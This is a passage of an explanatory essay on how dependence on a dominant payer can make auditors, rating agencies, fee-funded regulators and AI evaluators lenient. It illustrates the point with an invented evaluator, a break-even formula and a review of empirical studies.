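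Disclosing payers' names without amounts is less useful. *Regulation (EC) No 1060/2009 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), an EU law on credit rating agencies that Britain has kept, requires an agency to publicly name each rated entity or related third party that supplies more than 5% of its annual revenue. An agency with nobody to name has an HHI of at most 0.05, equivalent to at least 20 equal payers. But if it names one client, the public can't tell whether that client supplies 6% or 60%. An agency with nobody to name could also depend on a payer group whose members each supply less than 5%.

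### Measuring a payer's growth

All the measures so far describe a single year. Suppose that a year earlier the evaluator had revenue of $16 million, with $6 million from Lab A's group. Revenue has since grown by $4 million, and Lab A's group supplied $3 million of the increase, or 75%, compared with 37.5% of the earlier year's revenue.

A growing overseer becomes more dependent on a payer whenever the payer's share of the growth is larger than its existing share. Lab A supplied three-quarters of the evaluator's $4 million growth, which raised Lab A's share from 37.5% to 45%. If the same happened next year, the share would reach 50%, and if the pattern continued it would keep rising toward 75%.

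The EU already collects this kind of information about rating agencies. The January 2024 version of Regulation 1060/2009 on EUR-Lex (2024), the EU's law database, requires each agency to send its supervisor, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), a list of fast-growing clients by 31 March every year. The list covers clients that supplied more than 0.25% of the agency's worldwide revenue and whose "contribution to the growth rate" of its revenue in the previous financial year was more than 1.5 times the growth rate of its total revenue.

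The regulation defines a client broadly, to include subsidiaries and associated companies in which the client holds more than 20%. It also includes borrowers for whom the client negotiated the structure of a debt issue, if the agency received a fee for rating that issue. A bank that arranges many bond issues may be able to send a lot of business to another agency even if the borrowers pay the fees, so it makes sense to add those fees together.

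The growth test is hard to interpret. Lab A added $3 million to the evaluator's revenue of $16 million, which contributed 18.75 percentage points to the evaluator's growth rate of 25%. Read literally, the rule compares those two percentages. Their ratio is 0.75, so Lab A would not go on the list. No client could reach 1.5 on this reading unless the combined payments of all the others had fallen. The drafters may have meant to compare each client's own growth with the agency's. Lab A would then go on the list, because its payments grew by 50%, twice as fast as the evaluator's revenue.

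Neither reading works when an overseer's revenue is falling. If the evaluator's revenue fell from $20 million to $16 million while Lab A went on paying $9 million, Lab A's share would rise from 45% to 56% even though its payments hadn't grown. A multiple of a negative growth rate also has no useful meaning. The change in a payer's share, here 11 percentage points, works whether revenue is rising or falling. ESMA can calculate it without the list of fast-growing clients, because the regulation also requires agencies to report the fees they charge each client.

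## How a dominant payer could obtain leniency

An overseer that finds a serious failing at one of its payers can report it and risk losing the payer, or hide it and risk a scandal. As the payer's share of the overseer's revenue grows, an honest report could cost the overseer more, and the overseer has less other income to lose in a scandal.

### Why an auditor's other clients matter

DeAngelo described this trade-off for auditors in 1981. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, explain that her argument starts by assuming an audit costs the auditor less once it has learned how the client's business runs. Suppose the first audit of a company costs the auditor $1.4 million and each later one costs $1 million. A rival would have to learn the business first, so the existing auditor can charge $1.1 million a year and still keep the client.

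Auditors know this when they bid for new clients, and competition drives the first fee below cost. An auditor that charges $1.1 million from the start loses $300,000 on the first audit and earns it back over the next three, ignoring interest. The $100,000 a year that the client then pays above the auditor's costs is called a quasi-rent. If the client leaves after the first audit, the auditor never recovers its $300,000, so the client has some power over what the auditor reports.

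The auditor's other clients limit that power. If the auditor is caught hiding one client's losses, the others may leave, and the auditor would lose their quasi-rents too. Simunic and Stein describe the sum of those quasi-rents as a "collateral bond", a deposit that the auditor forfeits if it is caught cheating. An auditor with 100 such clients would risk $9.9 million a year to keep $100,000, while an auditor with two would risk only $100,000 to keep the same amount. This is why DeAngelo expected large audit firms to be more independent.

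The trade-off doesn't depend on how the quasi-rent arises. Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall much with experience, but the invented evaluator would be $6 million a year worse off without Lab A whether or not testing Lab A's models gets cheaper over time.

### The break-even share

A formula can show roughly how large a payer must be before hiding its failings costs less than reporting them. The one below simplifies DeAngelo's argument and isn't taken from her papers. It uses revenue instead of quasi-rents, and it needs four numbers:

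- *s* is the payer's share of the overseer's revenue.
- *d* is the chance that an honest adverse finding loses the payer.
- *p* is the chance that concealment comes to light.
- *k* is the fraction of its other income that the overseer then loses.

Honesty costs the overseer *ds* of its revenue on average. Concealment costs it *pk*(1 − *s*), because the rest of its income is 1 − *s* and it loses a fraction *k* of that with probability *p*. Honesty is therefore the cheaper choice when:

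*ds* < *pk*(1 − *s*)

Solving for *s* gives the break-even share:

*s* = *pk* / (*d* + *pk*)

Suppose concealment has a 10% chance of being exposed, exposure would cost the overseer half its other income, and an honest report has an 80% chance of losing the payer. The break-even share is 0.05 / 0.85, or 5.9% of the overseer's income. An overseer with equal-sized payers would need more than 17 for honesty to be more profitable than concealment. If an honest report has only a 20% chance of losing the payer, the break-even share rises to 20% and the overseer needs more than five.

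Lab A's 45% share is far above both figures. With the first set of numbers, an honest report about Lab A would cost the evaluator an average of $7.2 million a year, while concealment would cost it $550,000. Concealment would still cost less if exposure were certain, because the evaluator would lose half of its other $11 million, or $5.5 million. With the other numbers unchanged, the chance that Lab A leaves would have to fall to about 6% for an honest report to cost less than concealment.

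| Situation | *p* | *k* | *d* | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payer likely to leave | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 5.9% |
| Payer unlikely to leave | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 20% |
| Payer almost unable to leave | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 83% |
| Exposure costs all other income | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 | 11% |
| Exposure quite likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 24% |
| Exposure very unlikely | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6% |

Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI evaluators, and the numbers in the table are only illustrations. They still show why no single percentage limit suits every overseer. A 15% limit would be needlessly strict for an agency whose payers can't leave and far too loose for a certifier whose mistakes are almost never discovered.

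The formula leaves out some costs of concealment. It assumes that the payer stays even if the truth comes out, although the scandal may bankrupt the payer. If exposure always meant losing the payer too, the break-even share in the first case would rise from 5.9% to 6.7%. The formula also omits fines and lawsuits, which matter more. If exposure also brought damages equal to one year's revenue, the break-even share would be 18%.

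Using revenue instead of quasi-rents makes less difference for the invented evaluator. After subtracting the costs it would avoid if each payer left, the evaluator has $15 million to protect, of which $6 million, or 40%, comes from Lab A. The two measures would differ more for a payer whose work is expensive to do. For example, an overseer that earns $5 million from a payer and spends $4.9 million serving it has little reason to fear losing that payer.

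### Do large payers draw more scrutiny?

The formula treats the chance of exposure as fixed, but that chance may be higher for large clients. A large client's failure attracts more publicity, and Reynolds and Francis note that local businesses may learn the names of the auditors involved. Suppose a client supplies 20% of an office's revenue. If the chance of exposure is 10%, hiding the client's problems is much cheaper for the office than reporting them. If the client's prominence raises that chance to 50%, reporting them becomes cheaper. This could explain why the offices Reynolds and Francis studied were stricter with larger clients.

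However, scrutiny depends on how prominent a client is, which may have little to do with its share of the overseer's revenue. An obscure manufacturer can supply half the income of an equally obscure two-person certification body, which then has little chance of being exposed if it is lenient towards that client.

The two risks can also fall on different people within one organization. Using clients' sales as a stand-in for fees, Reynolds and Francis found that the largest client of each Big Five firm made up less than 0.2% of the firm's total, while clients averaged about 8% of the total for their local office. With a break-even share of 5.9%, the firm as a whole would be better off with an honest report, but the office might not be. The office would bear most of the loss if the client left but share the cost of a scandal with every other office.

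Some findings are hard for anyone to check. Elamin's *Believe Only What You See* compares two models of a credit rating agency that rates borrowers repeatedly. In the first, investors can never verify a rating, and no stable outcome exists in which the agency reveals what it knows. In the second, investors can sometimes verify a rating, and a patient enough agency is fully honest no matter how small the chance of verification. The first result agrees with the formula, since the break-even share is zero when *p* is zero. The second is more encouraging, because an agency that values the distant future has many years of income to lose.

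Elamin uses this difference to explain why ratings worked better for ordinary bonds than for structured finance, which bundles many loans into complex securities. AI evaluators face a similar difficulty. If an evaluator wrongly reports that a model's safeguards would stop a determined attacker, no one may discover the error unless such an attacker appears. Publishing the tests so that others can repeat them would make such errors more likely to be found before they cause harm.

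### Would a scandal cost the overseer its other payers?

DeAngelo's argument assumes that the other clients will leave an auditor caught cheating. They have a reason to leave if the readers of their accounts stop trusting the auditor, because its clean reports are then worth little. But clients don't necessarily want a strict auditor for its own sake, so if the readers don't notice the scandal or don't care, the other clients may stay. Some companies with something to hide may even hire the auditor.

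It therefore matters who the other payers are, as well as what share they pay. Labs B and C might keep paying an evaluator that had been lenient with Lab A, especially if their own customers require a certificate and accept one from any evaluator. The government and the foundation would probably stop their grants, because they pay for tests to learn about the dangers. An overseer with a few payers who care about accuracy could lose more from a scandal than one with many payers who want a pass.

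The value of an overseer's reputation also changes over time. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, list several influences on the value of a rating agency's reputation, including its fee income and the chance that the securities it rates will default. In a boom, fees are high and few securities default, so an agency can earn more by being lenient and an inflated rating is less likely to be discovered. An overseer that was safely below its break-even share in a recession could be above it a few years later, even if no payer's share had changed.

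### The exit threat

A payer has an exit threat if it can move its money to another overseer or stop paying. Without that threat, even a payer that supplies almost all of an overseer's revenue can't use the money to punish an honest report. A bank that is legally required to pay its supervisor and can't change supervisors has a *d* close to zero, so the break-even share is close to 100%. Paying overseers from a pooled fund also lowers *d*, as long as the payers don't choose who receives the money.

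The relevant probability, *d*, is how much more likely the payer is to leave after an honest report than after a lenient one. Suppose a lab plans to build its own testing team and has a 70% chance of ending its contract even after a lenient report. If an honest but adverse report would raise that to 80%, *d* is only 0.1, and the evaluator loses little by being honest. If the lab would otherwise have been certain to stay, the same 80% would make *d* 0.8, which is a serious threat.

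Auditors have reason to fear that an adverse finding will drive a client away. Reynolds and Francis note that companies change auditors more often after receiving a going-concern report. But leaving right after a bad report may look suspicious to investors or regulators. A payer that expects them to ask questions may prefer to stay and argue, which makes its threat to leave weaker than its share of revenue suggests.

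A client's leverage also depends on how many other customers the overseer could find. An auditor in a large city can look for a replacement among thousands of companies. If it could quickly replace three-quarters of the lost income, an 80% chance of losing the client would cost it only as much as a 20% chance of losing the income for good. Its break-even share would then be 20% instead of 5.9%. An evaluator of the most advanced AI models may have only a handful of possible customers and already work for most of them, so it can't replace Lab A by advertising for a similar company.

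### Two models in which reputation fails

Rating agencies have long argued that their reputation keeps them honest, because investors would ignore an agency that inflated its ratings. Economists examined this argument after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when many highly rated securities turned out to be bad investments. Two of the resulting models show how reputation can fail to keep an agency honest when its business is concentrated.

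Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, found that reputation keeps a rating agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. An agency that inflates those ratings may eventually lose its credibility and, with it, its other business, but this risk deters it only if that other business is large. When complex products supply most of its income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and it always inflates once its reputation is good enough, because it can then profit from investors' trust. An agency that investors already doubt has to be strict to win them back.

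As with the break-even share, the penalty for concealment is the loss of income from elsewhere. In the model, though, income is concentrated in a product line, which many different issuers could be paying for. The result applies most directly to a dominant payer when a few issuers create most of the complex products. Mathis and colleagues recommend a "platform-pays" system, in which a trading platform, rather than the issuer, would pay the agency.

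*Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation* (Frenkel, 2015) focuses on how the number of issuers affects a rating agency's incentive to inflate ratings. In the model, the agency wants investors to consider it credible and issuers to consider it lenient. An issuer knows how good its own securities are, so it can recognize a generous rating at once, while investors may have to wait for a default. In a market with few issuers, each comes back often and remembers how the agency treated it. The agency can then gain from inflating ratings to build a private reputation for leniency, even though it also cares about its public reputation.

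The break-even formula omits this gain because it counts only what the overseer might lose. If the overseer also expects concealment to bring in new business worth a fraction *g* of current revenue, the break-even share becomes (*pk* − *g*) / (*d* + *pk*). With the first set of numbers and a *g* of 2%, the share falls from 5.9% to 3.5%. If *g* is 5% or more with those numbers, concealment is cheaper than honesty however small the payer is.

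An overseer may be able to win back business through leniency even after its reputation has suffered. Baghai and Becker report in *Reputations and Credit Ratings* that Standard & Poor's lost much of the market for rating one kind of mortgage security because of a procedural mistake, then eased its standards for those securities and recovered part of its business. If other agencies can do the same, they lose less business from a scandal in the long run than they do at first.

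### Dependence on more than money

In sociology, Emerson (1962) argued more broadly in *Power-Dependence Relations* that one party's power over another equals the second party's dependence on the first. A party is more dependent the more it wants what the other controls and the harder that is to get elsewhere. An overseer can depend on a dominant payer for anything the overseer values, including early access to an unreleased model.

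Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied this idea to organizations in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the founding text of resource-dependence theory. *Resource Dependence Theory*, a set of online notes, summarizes the premise that organizations need resources controlled by other organizations, which gives those others power over them. The theory predicts that an organization will tend to accommodate whoever controls the resources it can't do without, and it doesn't require the overseer to work out the odds of a scandal.

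Dependence also runs in both directions. If Lab A needs the evaluator's report to win a government contract and no other evaluator can supply it, each has power over the other. If Lab A can later hire a second evaluator instead, it depends less on the first and can demand more from it. The first evaluator still gets 45% of its revenue from Lab A, so a measure of payer concentration would not show this change. Emerson gives a similar example of two children who have only each other to play with. When one makes another friend, Emerson predicts that this child will slowly come to dominate the other, even if neither understands why.

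An overseer can reduce its dependence in the ways Emerson lists for any weaker party. It can manage with less money or find other sources, which would lower Lab A's share. It can make itself more valuable to Lab A, for example by becoming the evaluator that Lab A's customers trust most. It can also agree with other evaluators that none of them will work for a lab that has dismissed one of them over an adverse finding. Such a pact would weaken Lab A's threat to leave without changing any payments.

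The weaker party may instead change its values so that giving in hurts less. Emerson calls this "cost reduction" and notes that it doesn't make the relationship more equal. An evaluator's staff might at first resent Lab A's requests for milder wording, then come to believe that mild wording is more professional. They would then comply without feeling any pressure, and if an outsider asked whether Lab A had influenced them, they would sincerely deny it.

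### Leniency without calculation

The formula assumes that an overseer knows it is hiding something. Don Moore, Philip Tetlock and colleagues argued in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006) that auditors often don't realize how far a conflict of interest has compromised them, and called the process moral seduction. Auditing requires many judgments on which honest people can differ, such as how much of their debt to a company customers will repay. An auditor who wants a client to pass tends to find the favorable reading more convincing. Each small concession also makes the next one harder to refuse, because refusing would mean admitting that the earlier ones were mistakes.

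Heavier penalties may do little to reduce this kind of bias. An auditor who believes the accounts are sound sees nothing to expose, so raising *p* or *k* gives them no new reason to object. A penalty might still help indirectly if it led the firm to have someone without ties to the client check the work.

There may also be no safe share of revenue. Bias can come from years of friendly contact or from wanting to please whoever is paying, and neither requires the client to be large. Enron provided 0.6% of Andersen's revenue, well below most of the break-even shares in the table, yet Andersen didn't correct its Houston team. Either pressure on the Houston office or bias could explain that.

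Bias can also affect what an overseer finds. DeAngelo defined audit quality as the probability that an auditor both discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. Suppose an auditor discovers 90% of breaches and reports 90% of those, so 81% of all breaches are reported. If familiarity with the client makes the auditor less curious and it discovers only 60%, the share reported falls to 54%, even though the auditor still reports 90% of what it finds. The break-even share would be the same in both cases, because it applies only once the overseer has found a problem.

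Laboratory evidence supports part of this argument. Keser, Özgümüs and colleagues (2017), in *An experimental investigation of rating-market regulation*, had participants act as rating agencies and as issuers, who could pay in advance for a rating. The penalty for untruthful ratings was large enough that an agency interested only in money would always tell the truth, and an issuer that expected the truth would never ask for a rating. In practice, issuers often asked, and agencies often rewarded them with good ratings that were untrue.

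The agencies in this experiment knew that their ratings were false, so the result is evidence that they were returning a favor, not that they were unconsciously biased. They may also have hoped that the issuer would come back. But they were lenient even when honesty was more profitable, so an overseer could still be lenient if every payer were below the break-even share.

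## Evidence from auditors and rating agencies chosen by their clients

Listed companies publish their accounts and their auditor's report, and some countries also make them publish the auditor's fees. Researchers can therefore check whether an auditor is more lenient with a client that supplies 20% of its fees than with one that supplies 2%. Most of these studies find no extra leniency toward more important clients, and several find that auditors are stricter with them. But auditors seem to have favored important clients in China before it strengthened its laws, and in Australia when several clients shared a director. Two well-known studies of rating agencies also suggest that the agencies favored large customers.

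### How researchers detect leniency

A lenient auditor and an honest one can issue the same clean report, so researchers need indirect signs of leniency. One sign is how often an auditor gives going-concern warnings to important clients, compared with other clients in equally poor financial condition.

The other common sign comes from accruals, the part of a company's profit that hasn't yet passed through its bank account. A sale in December counts toward this year's profit even if the customer pays in February. Many accruals depend on estimates, such as how many customers will never pay, and managers can skew those estimates to raise or lower profit. Researchers predict a company's normal accruals from figures such as its revenue growth and equipment, and call the rest "discretionary". A company with $100 million in assets, accruals of $12 million and predicted accruals of $5 million has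 discretionary accruals of $7 million, or 7% of assets.

Large discretionary accruals suggest that the auditor let management distort the reported figures. Most studies ignore whether the accruals raise or lower profit, because managers sometimes understate profit in a good year so they can report more in a bad one.

### Auditors who were stricter with important clients

Reynolds and Francis's full sample for 1996 contained 6,747 American companies and 499 audit offices, which had between 1 and 139 listed clients each. Of the 2,439 companies in financial trouble, 224, or 9.2%, received a going-concern warning. The estimates imply that if a typical one of these companies went from 8% of its office's business to 50%, its chance of a warning would rise from about 9% to about 14%. The 14% figure could be anywhere from 9% to 22% and still fit the data reasonably well. That range leaves little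 room for the possibility that important clients are much less likely to get a warning.

Important clients also had smaller discretionary accruals. These averaged 8.7% of assets across 4,952 companies, and the same rise in a client's share of the office's business, from 8% to 50%, was associated with accruals that were lower by about 1.6% of assets.

However, Reynolds and Francis calculated each client's share from the logarithm of its sales, which shrinks the differences between large and small clients. If an office has one client with sales of $10 million and another with sales of $10 billion, their shares are 36% and 64%. A high share in this study therefore mostly indicates that an office has few listed clients. The result is much better evidence about small offices, which losing a client would hurt most, than about an office with one giant client and many small ones.

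Australian companies must disclose their audit fees, so Craswell, Stokes and Laughton (2002), in *Auditor independence and fee dependence*, could examine fee dependence directly, for both the national firm and the local office. According to Krishnan and Hossain (2017), in *Do Audit Partners Succumb to Pressure from Important Clients?*, the study found that fee dependence did not affect how often auditors qualified their opinions (attached reservations to them) at either level. Krishnan and Hossain also report that Chung and Kallapur (2003), using data for 2000, found no link between a client's importance and its discretionary accruals.

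Insurers provide a more specific test because they must set aside reserves for claims they expect to pay, and an insurer that sets aside too little looks more profitable than it is. Gaver and Paterson (2007), in *The influence of large clients on office-level auditor oversight*, studied 562 American property and casualty insurers in 1993. Struggling insurers tended to set aside too little, but less so when they were important to their auditor's local office.

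Later studies looked at individual audit partners, who have fewer clients than an office and so more to lose if one leaves. In Australia the partner in charge signs the audit report by name, which lets researchers add up each partner's fees. Krishnan and Hossain did this for 2003 to 2015. Their sample had 11,565 observations, each of one financially troubled company in one year, and 26% included a going-concern warning. A client that supplied 10 percentage points more of its partner's fees was about 0.7 percentage points more likely to get a warning and had slightly smaller discretionary accruals.

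*Client Importance and Audit Quality at the Individual Audit Partner, Office, and Firm Levels* found more warnings and smaller discretionary accruals among clients that supplied a larger share of their partner's audit fees. The study covered 2,939 Australian companies from 2003 to 2017, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Does client 'importance' affect audit partner independence?*. When Krishnan and Hossain also included a client's share of the office's fees, only its share of the partner's fees was related to either result. That supports measuring dependence at the level of the people who write the findings.

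Two of Krishnan and Hossain's other results are less reassuring. Clients that mattered more to their partner were more likely to report a profit just above zero, which can indicate that managers adjusted the figures to avoid a loss. This result depended on how the researchers scaled profits, and very few companies had profits in that range. The stronger result was that auditors earning a larger share of their fees from non-audit services gave fewer warnings and allowed larger discretionary accruals. An auditor's reports may therefore depend on what it sells as well as on how much each client pays.

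### Results that changed with the law

Chen, Sun and Wu (2010), in *Client importance, institutional improvements, and audit quality in China*, studied when individual Chinese auditors issued modified opinions, which are audit reports that contain a reservation or a warning. From 1995 to 2000, auditors were less likely to issue these opinions to their more important clients. From 2001 to 2004, after legal reforms that gave investors more protection, they were more likely to issue them to important clients than to others. Chen, Sun and Wu conclude that the reforms led auditors to care more about the consequences of a bad audit than about the fees from an important client. An analysis of regulators' penalties supported the findings.

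The break-even formula would predict this if the reforms made exposure more likely or more expensive. But China's economy and stock markets also changed quickly in those years, so comparing the two periods can't isolate the effect of the law.

After Enron collapsed, the US Congress tightened the rules for auditors with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Li (2009), in *Does Client Importance Affect Auditor Independence at the Office Level?*, compared 2001, the year before the law, with 2003, the year after it. In 2001 a client's share of the local audit office's fees had no significant relation to its chance of a going-concern warning, but in 2003 clients with larger shares were more likely to get one.

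Kao, Li and Zhang extended the comparison to 2011 in *Did SOX influence the association between fee dependence and auditors' propensity to issue going-concern opinions?* They found little relation between fee dependence and going-concern opinions after 2003, and they think the stricter reports of 2003 were probably a temporary reaction to public scrutiny. Anyone who judged auditors by their conduct just after Enron would therefore have been too optimistic about later years, although Kao and colleagues did not find that auditors became lenient toward important clients.

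Weaker enforcement may also explain some results from Taiwan. Krishnan and Hossain report that Chi and colleagues (2012) found that, from 1990 to 2009, partners at smaller Taiwanese firms compromised for important clients while partners at the largest firms did not. But leniency has also appeared in countries with strong courts. In Britain, Ferguson and colleagues (2004) found that clients more important to their auditor's office had larger discretionary accruals and were more likely to correct their accounts later.

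### Clients that share a director

Hossain, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Networked Clients' Economic Importance on Audit Quality*, examined the financial pressure on an auditor whose clients share a director, which a list of each client's fees would not show. A company's audit committee is a group of directors who deal with the auditor and influence whether the company keeps it. Suppose one director sits on the audit committees of Companies X and Y, and the same partner audits both. If the partner offends X, the director may recommend replacing the partner at Y too, so the partner has Y's fees in mind when reporting on X.

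The study covered Australian companies from 2003 to 2011 and measured, for each company, the share of the partner's fee income that came from other companies linked to it in this way. Where links existed, that share averaged 18%. The estimates imply that a share of that size cut the chance of a first going-concern warning for an average company in financial trouble from about 16%, the rate observed in the sample, to about 9%. Discretionary accruals were also larger, by about 1.4% of assets, when the linked companies supplied at least 15% of the partner's fees.

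A company's own share of the partner's fees didn't have this effect. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the risk of a lawsuit offsets the influence of a large client's own fees, whereas Y may have no reason to sue over a bad audit of X. The links therefore come closer than a client's own share to showing how dependence affects an auditor who doesn't fear being sued.

The evidence is thin, though. Linked companies supplied at least 10% of the partner's fees in only about 100 of the 2,232 observations. At the average rate, about 16 of those would have included a first warning, but the estimates imply 7 or 8. The result for discretionary accruals also became statistically insignificant when the researchers compared each company with itself in other years.

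Still, the study is a reason to look beyond ownership when grouping payers. X and Y may have different owners and managers, so the common-control rule would list them separately. An observer should at least note when the same person chooses the overseer for more than one payer.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in whose income they divide by, what they count as leniency and how much legal risk the auditors faced.

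| Study | Sample | Client's share of | Sign of leniency | Treatment of important clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reynolds and Francis | US, 1996 | Office | Fewer warnings, larger accruals | Stricter |
| Craswell and colleagues | Australia | Firm and office | Fewer qualified opinions | No difference |
| Gaver and Paterson | US insurers, 1993 | Office | Low reserves | Stricter |
| Chen, Sun and Wu | China, 1995–2004 | Individual auditor and office | Fewer modified opinions | Lenient to 2000, then stricter |
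| Li | US, 2001 and 2003 | Office | Fewer warnings | No difference, then stricter |
| Hossain and colleagues | Australia, 2003–2011 | Partner (linked clients' share) | Fewer first warnings, larger accruals | More lenient |
| Krishnan and Hossain | Australia, 2003–2015 | Partner and office | Fewer warnings, larger accruals | Mostly stricter |

Auditors' fear of lawsuits and reputational damage could explain much of this pattern, including the change in China and the results for linked clients. But it doesn't fit all the Australian results. The largest accounting firms have the most money and reputation to lose, so they should be especially strict with important clients. Krishnan and Hossain found this strictness only at smaller firms, mostly in small offices, and not at the Big Four, the four largest firms of their period.

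How a firm pays its partners may also matter. *Going-Concern Opinions* (2000) compared accounting firms that pay partners mainly from their own office's profits with firms that pay them from worldwide profits. The pay plan didn't directly affect how partners reported on troubled clients, but the relation between a client's size and its chance of a going-concern warning differed between the two kinds of firm. Two offices that depend equally on a few clients' fees could therefore give their partners different reasons to please a large client.

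Important clients are also hard to compare fairly with others, because companies choose their auditors and auditors choose their clients. None of these studies assigned auditors to companies at random, as an experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat did for some factories. *Client Influence and Auditor Independence Revisited* found that auditors were more likely to resign from a risky client if it was influential in their office. Resigning is a strict response, but it also removes some of the most troublesome large clients from later comparisons, so those that remain may have cleaner accounts because auditors kept the safer ones.

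Hardies, Hossain and Chapple (2021), in *Archival research on audit partners*, reviewed 42 studies of how partners' characteristics and circumstances, including the importance of their clients, relate to audit quality. Twenty-four did nothing specific to address the non-random matching of partners and clients. Only two looked at what happened when a company changed audit partners, which the reviewers consider a better test because the company and the accounting firm stay the same.

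Large clients also differ from small ones in ways that affect their audit reports. In Krishnan and Hossain's raw data, important clients received fewer going-concern warnings than others, so someone who looked only at those figures would have concluded that auditors favored them. The relation reversed only after the researchers adjusted for factors such as company size, debts and losses.

An adjustment can't remove every such difference, and one of them could make an ordinary auditor look strict. A company in trouble needs more audit work, so its fee may rise in the same year that it deserves a warning. Suppose a client normally pays $200,000 of a partner's $1 million in fees, and the extra work adds $100,000. The client's share rises from 20% to 27%. A study that uses actual fees could find that important clients get more warnings even if the partner pays no attention to their importance.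 This objection applies less to Reynolds and Francis, because they used clients' sales instead of fees.

*The effect of big four office size on audit quality* found that larger offices gave more going-concern warnings and allowed smaller discretionary accruals, after adjusting for each client's share of the office's business. A client tends to have a larger share in a small office, so researchers who don't adjust for office size may attribute leniency to dependence when the cause is a shortage of staff or expertise. This might explain some findings of leniency, but it can't explain why Reynolds and Francis found stricter reports.

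### What the signs of leniency miss

Going-concern warnings are rare (3.8% of the companies in Reynolds and Francis's full sample received one), so for most companies the lack of one doesn't show whether the auditor was lenient. An auditor might let a profitable client overstate its sales for years without having reason to consider a warning.

More warnings don't necessarily mean better audits, either. Suppose 20 of an auditor's 100 troubled clients will fail within a year. An auditor that issues warnings about exactly those 20 has made no mistakes. Another auditor that issues warnings about 40 clients, including only 10 of the 20, would count as twice as strict in most of these studies but would miss half the failures. Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange observe that few studies of fees for non-audit services have tested whether auditors' reports were accurate. The same problem affects research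 on client importance, where Reynolds and Francis asked whether fear of lawsuits was making auditors too cautious with large clients.

Discretionary accruals can be estimated for more companies, but the estimates depend on the model that predicts normal accruals. If a company's business is unusual, the model may predict its accruals badly and make honest accounts look manipulated. Corrections to published accounts are better evidence that an auditor missed or allowed a misstatement, but only three of the 42 studies that Hardies and colleagues reviewed used them. Many used audit fees as a measure of quality, assuming that a higher fee pays for more work. Fees are a poor measure of quality in studies of dependence, because a higher fee also gives the auditor more to lose if the client leaves.

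Much of auditors' leniency may also occur before a company publishes anything. An auditor can ask a client to correct its draft accounts, and outsiders normally don't learn whether the auditor asked or dropped the request. In *Client importance and audit quality*, Chen, Li and Chi obtained data on these corrections in China and found that partners did lower-quality audits for clients that mattered more to them. Their result is hard to compare with the others because the country and the measure both differ. But it suggests that studies of published reports could miss the main way auditors accommodate a large client.

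### Rating agencies and large issuers

Researchers can check whether a rating was too generous by looking at what investors paid for the security and how it performed later. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2012) does this for American mortgage-backed securities, which pay investors from the repayments on many home loans. It compares securities from large issuers, which buy many ratings, with similarly rated securities from small issuers.

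During the boom of 2004 to 2006, investors demanded higher interest on large issuers' securities than on similar ones from small issuers. The prices of large issuers' securities also fell further afterwards, mostly for those sold during the boom. Investors thus seem to have suspected that the agencies rated large issuers generously, and the later losses suggest they were right. But the large issuers' loans might also have been riskier in ways that neither the ratings nor the researchers' adjustments captured.

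Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured debt ratings*, measured how much business each issuer brought to each agency. An issuer can be a major customer of one agency and a minor customer of another, so this measure comes closer to a payer's share than the issuer's overall size does. After adjusting for differences among issuers and for many signs of credit risk, they found that agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business. The advantage was larger for very complex securities and during the credit boom.

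Neither study measured an issuer's share of an agency's total revenue, so they can't show how large that share must be for the issuer to get favorable treatment. They do suggest large customers can get better treatment from an agency that cares about its reputation. The agencies were rating securities that were hard to check, during a boom when few defaulted. They also had less to fear from lawsuits than auditors do, because American courts had often treated ratings as opinions.

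### What a high largest-payer share tells an observer

Suppose an observer believes that 10% of audit firms are lenient with their largest client, then learns that one firm gets an unusually high share of its income from a single client. If 30% of lenient firms and 25% of honest ones have such a high share, the chance that this firm is lenient rises to about 12%. If the figure for lenient firms were 60% instead, the chance would rise to about 21%. These percentages are invented, but most of the audit studies are closer to the first case. The studies of rating agencies and of Chinese auditors before 2001 give more reason to worry, because overseers in those settings had less to fear from being wrong.

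The audit studies also provide little evidence about organizations that depend on one payer as heavily as the invented evaluator depends on Lab A. Half of the troubled companies that Reynolds and Francis studied each made up about 3% or less of their audit office's business. Individual partners often depend much more on one client, but they work for firms that can pay them from other income or give them other clients. An independent evaluator that gets 45% of its income from one payer has no larger firm to support it.

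A closer comparison is the auditor of Equity Funding, an American financial company that collapsed in 1973 after inventing many insurance policies. Krishnan and Hossain note that the company had supplied more than 40% of its auditor's fees, a fact that the Cohen Commission singled out. One scandal can't show how often auditors this dependent on one client are lenient, because nobody keeps a list of those whose clients were honest.

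An observer can learn more by finding out what a dissatisfied client gains by leaving. Reynolds and Francis describe earlier research on American companies that changed auditors. Those that left after a going-concern warning didn't get a more favorable report from the next auditor, but those whose auditors had strictly limited their accruals had some success in finding a more lenient auditor. The threat to leave may therefore be more useful to a client in disputes over estimates than over whether it can stay in business. If an overseer depends heavily on one client, an observer should look most closely at its borderline judgments about that client and compare them with its judgments about smaller clients in similar condition.

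## Evidence from regulators funded by fees

A bank has to pay whichever agency supervises it, whereas a company can dismiss its auditor. Many agencies are funded by such compulsory fees. Half of the regulators that the OECD covers get all their funding from fees, which is especially common among water regulators. A large payer that can't leave should have little influence over the agency.

The best-known case against that view is the American agency that supervised Washington Mutual, its largest payer. The agency was plainly too lenient with Washington Mutual, but it was also lenient with much smaller banks, which weakens the case as evidence about payer concentration.

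### The agency and its largest payer

Washington Mutual was a savings bank, or thrift, with about $300 billion in assets. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised it until September 2008, when it became the largest bank to fail in American history. The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010) found that the bank supplied 12% to 15% of the agency's fee revenue from 2003 to 2008. The OTS charged thrifts a total of $267.3 million in 2008, so Washington Mutual probably paid between $32 million and $40 million that year.

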